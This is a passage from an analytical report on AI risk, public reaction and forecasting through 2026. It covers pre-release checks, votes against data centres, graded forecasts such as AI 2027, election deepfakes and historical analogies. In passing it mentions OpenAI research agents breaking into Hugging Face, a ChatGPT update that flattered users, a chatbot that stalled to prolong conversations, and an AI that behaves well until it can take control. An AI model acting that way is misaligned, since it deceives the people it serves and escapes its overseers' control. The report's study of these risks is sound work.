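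Commentators disagreed about whether this reaction was excessive or inadequate. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the disclosure that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Two months later, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI, and that talk of "rogue" agents made software sound like a mind. Both complaints can be partly right. By September the incident had attracted plenty of attention, but the main changes it led to were ones OpenAI had chosen for itself. Orben's cycle predicts roughly this mixture, although concern about the break-in was a response to a documented event, unlike the vague fears about radio.

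### Checks before release

The American government had taken stronger action before the incident. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order had said it did not create a licensing requirement.

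These events count against a simple version of the pacing problem, because officials stretched existing powers and acted within days. But acting quickly made the process less open. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge what the government was checking for or whether the checks made anyone safer.

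Checks before release would also have missed the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release. To prevent a repeat, a government would have to supervise how companies test their models as well as what they sell.

### Data centres and the Manchester Compact

The public's clearest decision about AI in 2026 was to oppose data centres. On 3 November, American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

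These votes stopped data centres from being built, which prevented the harms that prompted the votes, such as water use, at least locally. But a company may build its data centre in another county, and the votes did not directly address hacking or lost jobs. The quick response fits the theories, because residents can see a proposed building and read their electricity bills, and a town can refuse a data centre much more easily than it can close one.

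Britain tried to act early on a much larger scale. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

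The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent because governments signed it before the worst damage happened. But it limited a short list of chemicals that a small number of companies made and that scientists could measure in the air. Human control of AI is much harder to define, and a country could secretly break a promise to maintain it. Disclosure of incidents would be easier to check, and it responds more directly to what went wrong in July. Even a strict duty to report would have helped little in late May, when OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what its agents were doing.

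## How past forecasts of AI's social effects have turned out

A government that acts before the worst harm occurs, as Britain hopes to, relies on forecasts. Enough predictions about AI have now reached their target dates to check how good such forecasts are. The record only partly supports the idea that forecasters do better on what AI can do than on how it affects society. Social effects would be expected to be harder to forecast because they follow from a longer causal chain and depend on many people's decisions.

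### A story written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then a plausible 2023 that followed from it, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions from the first three years and graded them.

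| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column adds up the yearly figures. The post's own total row gives 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which looks like an addition error.

More than half of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, though the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. The grading is rough. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were also hard to get wrong, but others were impressive. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵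 calculations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed out that Grok-2, a model trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵.

The annual State of AI Report rates 33 of the 69 forecasts it has made since 2018 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Each forecast covered only the year ahead.

Kokotajlo's technical claims seemed to the grader more accurate than his claims about society. Two of the worst misses were economic predictions: that enthusiasm for chatbots would fade in 2024 because most people who wanted one would already have it, and that new factories would ease the chip shortage.

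Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). He had correctly predicted that models would write notes to themselves before answering and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026. He denied that he generally exaggerates AI's effects. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, which was an underestimate, and AI has no visible effect on world economic growth. But he conceded that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which takes up more of the story than any other social effect.

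### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared the speed of real events with the speed in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on that measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

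Across all the measures, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, though that figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was much slower than predicted. The scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5.

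One of the weakest measures, at only 17 per cent, was how much AI speeds up AI research, on which the whole scenario depends. One of the scenario's authors, quoted by Second Thoughts, said this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. For example, a forecaster might think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and expect 1.5 a year later, then decide that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.33 now. Measured from the old starting point, only 15 per cent of the predicted gain has happened, although the speedup has actually grown by more than predicted. The low score is therefore better evidence that the group misjudged AI's usefulness in 2025 than that AI's usefulness has grown slowly.

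In August the group regraded the scenario and put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75 per cent as his working figure. This does not necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up, because the new grading left out older predictions, including the disappointing benchmark scores. The largest error this time was social. The survey the group had chosen to measure how much the public cares about AI showed no increase, although the group thought AI was obviously more prominent than a year before. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026, but there was no sign of that.

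Both gradings come from people with a stake in the result, though they published their calculations and admitted an error in one of their original graphs. The bigger limitation is that the period graded so far contains hardly any harm. The scenario's claims about danger concern what happens after AI takes over AI research, and a good record on revenue is very weak evidence that those claims are right.

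### What larger groups of forecasters expected

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI's abilities poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results. Three were on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7 per cent chance, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

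The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were. So they did not simply underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

In a later survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's abilities and social effects at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

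| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

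Respondents in this survey forecast AI's abilities clearly better than its effects on society. They expected half the revenue and three times the public concern that occurred, so no simple correction, such as assuming that society always changes less than enthusiasts think, would have fixed both errors. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. But even tripling the true figure of $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

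The two exercises differ in timing more than in subject. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, tournament participants forecast events up to three years away. Survey respondents forecast about a year ahead, and most of the benchmarks they were asked about were already improving quickly. Forecasters can do well at predicting AI abilities a year ahead when they have a trend to extend. Social effects often have no such trend, and harm usually has no agreed measure either. For example, one survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to persuade people, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

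### Elections

In Kokotajlo's story, language models let Russia and others produce far more propaganda for the same money by 2024. Political campaigns also train models to shift opinion and use polls to measure success. By 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right.

Many people shared the milder part of this forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American senators in May 2023 that he was worried about AI's power to manipulate voters. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most serious global risk of the next two years.

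People did try to mislead voters with AI in 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won easily, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. Convincing fakes also help politicians deny what is real, as when Donald Trump falsely claimed in August that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI.

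But researchers who counted such cases found few. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was an "accelerant" of foreign influence but not yet a revolutionary tool. These counts miss AI content that nobody recognised as such, and they measure how much material circulated without measuring how many votes it changed.

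AI's effect is unclear in two elections that look like exceptions. In Slovakia in September 2023, a fake recording in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the election spread two days before the vote, and his party lost. The polls had been close, however, and nobody has established that the recording affected the result. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The published evidence mostly concerned networks of accounts and paid influencers, which do not require AI.

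The fakes of 2025 were more realistic, but there is little sign that they worked better. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fabricated news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denied it and won with about 63 per cent of the vote. In the United States, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee openly published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying aloud a quote he had given to a news website.

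The American midterms of November 2026 are too recent for good studies of what influenced voters. US intelligence agencies did not publish their assessment of foreign interference in the 2020 election until March 2021. A lack of reported manipulation would also be weaker evidence than it was in 2024, because fewer people were looking. In 2025 the government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cut back election work at its cybersecurity agency, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The AI industry itself tried to influence the midterms by conventional means, as investors and executives set up a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million.

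### Why the manipulation was smaller than expected

Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 uses of AI in the elections of 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. For the other half, they argued, people could have achieved much the same effect cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or putting a false caption on a real one. On this view, making lies cheaper changed little because lies were already plentiful, and their influence is limited by how many people want to believe them.

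Voters are also hard to persuade. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from campaigns has, on average, no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Conversations with AI seem to persuade them more effectively. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot.

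Defences may also have helped to limit the harm. In February 2024 regulators ruled that existing law banned unsolicited automated calls with AI voices, and OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. If the warnings led to these measures, the forecast helped to prevent what it predicted. But the measures can hardly be the main reason the harm was limited, because other image generators, including the one built into X, made pictures of the candidates quite freely.

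Kokotajlo used to say governments and campaigns had been slower to exploit the technology than he feared, but he told Collier he was no longer sure. He also thinks he misjudged politics, an error unrelated to AI's capabilities. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be steering public debate to the left. He expected them to use AI to do this better, and he expected conservatives to respond by building a separate internet. Instead the companies grew more neutral or moved towards Trump.

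Kokotajlo adds that the effect may have been as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That could be true of hidden persuasion, but an internet divided into separate territories would be hard to miss, and it has not appeared.

The evidence best fits the explanation that attention is scarce. If that is right, making fakes even cheaper to produce should have little effect on future elections. The danger would grow if voters routinely asked chatbots about politics, because voters would then be starting the conversation themselves. Kokotajlo points out that a competent manipulator would bias such a chatbot only very slightly. Collier replies that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions, and that developers have found it hard to change this.

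### Chatbots that flatter and befriend

AI did change some people's beliefs profoundly, though mostly not about politics. The story from 2021 twice came close to predicting this. It mentions a stereotype of the lonely man "whose only friend is a chatbot" and who thinks it is conscious, but only as a reason why enthusiasm fades. It also describes a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking, finds that it stalls to prolong conversations, and easily fixes the problem.

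Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even praising plainly bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, the company had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

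The quick correction addressed only flattery that everyone could see. People who are becoming attached to a chatbot, or deluded with its encouragement, may be very satisfied with it. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intimate conversation with a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is around 560,000 people a week.

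This figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are unwell for other reasons.

A few people did give specific warnings. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a medical journal that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because the conversations feel so real. But the subject was far less prominent than election manipulation. Election forecasts involved an obvious adversary and a fixed date, and journalists and officials prepared for both. Companion chatbots were popular products that caused harm in private while doing roughly what their users wanted, and there was no attacker to look for. The shortage of attention that protected voters also didn't protect these users, some of whom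 talked to their chatbots for hours a day.

One reader of Collier's interview argued that the propaganda forecast had come true in another form, through flattering chatbots and systems that choose what people see. The argument has some merit, since the predicted propaganda and these systems both involve software that learns from people's reactions how to influence them. But the forecast was about political campaigns and a divided internet, and it should not count as correct just because a different harm had a related cause.

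### Predictions that AI would not outdo people

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance causes most of the remaining error in human forecasts, so trained people are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

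AI had caught up with people at forecasting by the summer of 2026 but had not clearly passed them. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though the four best individual forecasters were still human.

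Other comparisons have produced similar results. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and AI systems forecast at the same time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people, but reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings he cites are public. On 20 August, a bot led a large Metaculus tournament,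 and bots held five of the top ten places.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was therefore still correct in late 2026, but only narrowly. Their reasoning has not yet been properly tested. If chance sets the limit, the bots' scores should level off near zero. A clear and lasting lead over the professionals would show that people had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge because few experiments give participants something to lose if they are persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that many tests only ask whether people believe a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes an experiment with more at stake. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers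 while a person or an AI tried to steer them, sometimes towards wrong answers. The AI succeeded more often, and participants whom it misled earned less. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively. The human persuaders were ordinary people who could earn a bonus but had no special training, and losing a small prize because of bad information is very different from knowingly doing something dangerous.

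Both camps had also predicted in Asterisk that AI would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 came much sooner than most people expected. In July, AI solved a problem that had been open since 1939, and other mathematicians verified the answer by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

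Whether the joint prediction has failed depends on what "independently" means. Levent Alpöge guided the approach, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes this division of labour as typical of the November results, in which people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. Checking no longer needs much human help, since a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. The remaining human contributions are choosing the question and having the first idea of how to attack it, and AI did worst at choosing questions in the research tests of 2026. The prediction will clearly have failed if an AI picks its own question and produces an answer that specialists in the field go on to use.

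## What past technologies can and cannot tell us about AI risk

Forecasts about AI can draw on only a few years of results, and little of the harm that people fear most has occurred in that time. Many people therefore argue from older technologies. An optimist may cite electricity and a pessimist the atomic bomb, and each can usually find a case that supports their view.

### Turning a historical case into a test

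A case tests a theory only if the theory makes a prediction that could have turned out wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that a technology will usually spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust. Bostrom's "easy nukes" argument predicts disaster if a very destructive technology becomes cheap and easy to obtain. Perrow's theory predicts occasional serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, however careful the operators are. The central claim of *AI 2027* is the hardest to test this way, because no earlier technology ran its own research. Computers have long helped engineers design better chips, but people decided what to build.

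The choice of cases can also determine how reliable early warnings seem. Leaded petrol and tobacco are famous because the early warnings about them were right, and few people remember warnings about products that turned out to be harmless. Suppose people gave 200 warnings in some period and ten came true. A historian who studied only those ten disasters would find an early warning of each and might conclude that such warnings are reliable, even though only one in 20 was right.

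To avoid this mistake, the historian needs to set a rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. One rule would be to take every product that a national health agency warned about between 1970 and 1990, along with a random sample of products it did not warn about. The historian could then count both the warnings that proved wrong and the harms the agency missed.

Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did something similar when they compared regulation in Europe and the United States, using 100 risks drawn at random from a list of nearly 3,000. They found that neither side was consistently more cautious, according to Garnett and Parsons (2017) in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. If they had picked only famous examples, such as Europe's resistance to genetically modified food, Wiener and colleagues could easily have reached a different conclusion.

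### Laplace's rule and the reference-class problem

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician born in 1749, proposed a way to turn a record of past cases into a probability. His rule of succession is:

chance of the outcome in the next case = (past cases with the outcome + 1) ÷ (all past cases + 2)

The rule assumes that the outcome has some fixed chance of occurring and that, before any cases are known, every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. With no cases, the rule estimates the chance at 50 per cent. Each case without the outcome lowers that estimate.

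In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies (GPTs), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. None has caused human extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 26, or about 3.8 per cent, that the next one will. Baig's *Is AI a GPT* (2024) points out that nanotechnology was only a prediction. Excluding it leaves 23 cases and raises the chance to 4 per cent.

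But AI is also an invention. If we take 1,000 inventions, none of which caused extinction, the rule gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 40, although they come from the same history and the same formula. A new case can be grouped with many different sets of past cases, and the base rate depends on which set the forecaster chooses, which is known as the reference-class problem.

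Most of the 1,000 inventions in the larger set would be things like staplers, which could never have killed everyone, so their safety is hardly evidence about AI. The problem with the shorter list is that it is unclear what belongs on it. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asked why it included the wheel but not the ball-bearing, the pulley or the lever. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, accept that whether a technology counts as general-purpose is a matter of degree. They say the electronic computer clearly did not count in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but that people can argue about when this changed. They also note that some scholars recognise only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution. With three cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 20 per cent.

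A shorter list of technologies produces a higher risk estimate because the estimate then depends more on Laplace's starting assumption. Someone who applied the rule before the first farms would have given humanity only a 1 in 25 chance of surviving all 24 technologies. Few people would accept Laplace's assumption for printing or the bicycle. A forecaster can start from a much lower risk, but cannot determine from the 24 cases how low it should be.

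The list was also meant to help explain economic growth, so Bekar and colleagues look for features such as a wide range of uses and a lack of close substitutes. None of their criteria concerns danger. The list omits nuclear weapons, although many people would think of them first if asked which invention could cause extinction.

### Nobody can record a past extinction

No list of past technologies can include one that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write the list. If 100 civilisations on separate planets each invented 24 general-purpose technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of destroying its inventors, about eight civilisations would survive. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 98 would. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation would find the same record of 24 technologies and no extinctions.

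Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some argue that it is not, because nobody could have observed anything else. Others reply that it is some evidence, because people are more likely to survive if their technologies are safe. If the first group is right, the 24 cases should not lower the initial 50 per cent estimate from Laplace's rule, and the rule is useless for estimating the risk of extinction.

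People can only look back on a history that they survived, so the historical record can understate the risk of catastrophe. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for this effect. It distorts the record of smaller catastrophes less, because they leave survivors to count them. If new technologies had often come close to killing everyone, one would expect some to have killed a tenth of humanity. The Second World War, the deadliest war in history, killed about 3 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about dangers that usually cause smaller disasters first, and an AI that behaved well until it could take control might cause no earlier disasters.

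### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known collection of missed warnings comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its first report on "late lessons from early warnings", published in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos and the collapse of fisheries. According to its *Twelve late lessons*, the agency asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency also asked them to judge decisions by the standards of the time, a sensible protection against hindsight.

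The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol and the insecticide DDT. It concluded that in its historical health cases there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses had been slow to act and sometimes obstructive.

The agency chose its topics on the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy concerned with environmental and occupational health. It then approached experts who had studied each subject in depth. These experts know their cases well, but someone who has spent years studying the harm from a chemical may be slow to conclude that regulators were right to wait. Nearly all the cases are also harms that regulators missed, so they are good evidence of how people ignore warnings but not of how often warnings turn out to be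 wrong.

The agency knew about this gap. While preparing the first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but found none suitable. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and classified them as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
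|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

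The other three false alarms were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, the American regulator's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that proved much milder than expected.

Only four of the 88 counted as false alarms, partly because the definition was strict. Regulators had to have acted, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, objected that this confidence was a subjective judgement and that the definition excluded campaigns that did not lead to regulation. The second objection matters for forecasting, because the claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism was false whether or not any government acted on it. However, not all 11 unregulated alarms were false.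 They include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

How we count the unsettled cases makes even more difference. If we count only the real risks and the false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to more than half. At least one has moved in that direction, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

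The 88 cases also include only warnings that someone had called false alarms. Most came from a few works by critics of regulation, some of whom had also dismissed global warming and damage to the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner show that these critics were often wrong, but they cannot estimate from these cases what share of all warnings were false. Their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is therefore too strong.

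A false alarm can still be a reasonable response to the evidence. In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One died. Experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine. Officials suspended the campaign in December because a rare nerve disease seemed more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible at the time. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Storing it would have avoided the side effects, though others feared that the vaccine would then reach people too late.

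The 1976 swine flu warning is easy to classify as a false alarm because no epidemic came even though four fifths of Americans were unvaccinated. When a precaution protects almost everyone, a false alarm looks the same as a warning that worked. The best evidence then comes from places that took few precautions, or from what happened after people relaxed them.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In another answer he mentioned a possible 25. By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, though Israel probably also had bombs. Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on world politics, put the number of nuclear powers at nine.

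Kennedy qualified the forecast with "unless we are successful" while explaining why he still wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) omits these words from the quotation, which makes his conditional warning look like a simple prediction.

The forecast drew on a secret memo from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), the memo listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs.

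McNamara also estimated how soon each country could test a weapon and how much it wanted one, which allows a rough test of whether capability or motive better predicts who will build a bomb. Canada could have tested a weapon within one or two years, sooner than any other country without the bomb except China, but its motivation was "very low" and it never built one. China and Israel were more strongly motivated, and both built one. McNamara rated India's motivation as low but said it depended on China. China tested a bomb in 1964, and India tested a device ten years later. Motive was not a perfect guide, since Egypt wanted a bomb and never got one, but assuming that every country able to build a bomb would do so would have led to a much worse forecast.

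Prevention also helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Most governments joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. South Korea and Taiwan, which were not on McNamara's list of eight, both began secret weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure, so the danger there was real. According to Lavoy, American intelligence analysts concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than they once thought, and that the drawbacks of trying had mostly grown. The danger had therefore been overstated for some countries, such as Canada.

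The control of nuclear weapons is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI. Inspectors could watch the small number of plants that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. Most governments and companies also want capable AI, so a lack of motive will limit its spread less than it limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California.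 They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that depended on each experiment's risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The American government issued strict rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. If the rules had been preventing frequent disasters, accidents should have become more common as the rules loosened and the work expanded. Thousands of laboratories now use recombinant DNA methods, and companies have sold insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s. Nobody has shown that a modified organism caused an epidemic, though the origin of Covid remains in dispute. Government scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus was.

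The risk of accidents in ordinary experiments therefore seems to have been overstated. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted the alarm. But the pause was short, and the scientists could not have known how risky the experiments were without doing some of the research. This finding also does not apply to every experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice.

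The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering set aside the separate question of deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme. Decades of safely producing insulin with genetic engineering are therefore weak evidence about what Bostrom calls "easy nukes", technologies that would make it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.

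### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and food shortages as the errors spread from one system to another. Perrow's theory made such a chain of failures seem plausible, and the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* included a postscript on the problem. By common estimates, governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. There were few serious failures when 2000 arrived. According to edie, the European Environment Agency might examine the date problem, among other possible false alarms, after its first volume.

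The errors were real, and engineers found many of them in advance by setting computers' clocks forward. Some remained after the repairs and caused harm. In Sheffield, a program that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

People disagree about what would have happened without the Y2K repairs. Countries that started late and spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also avoided disaster, as did many small businesses that had done almost nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the money was wasted. But the comparisons are not entirely fair, because software companies sent the same fixes to all their customers, prepared or not, and late starters could copy solutions that others had paid to find. Some of the less prepared countries also relied less on computers.

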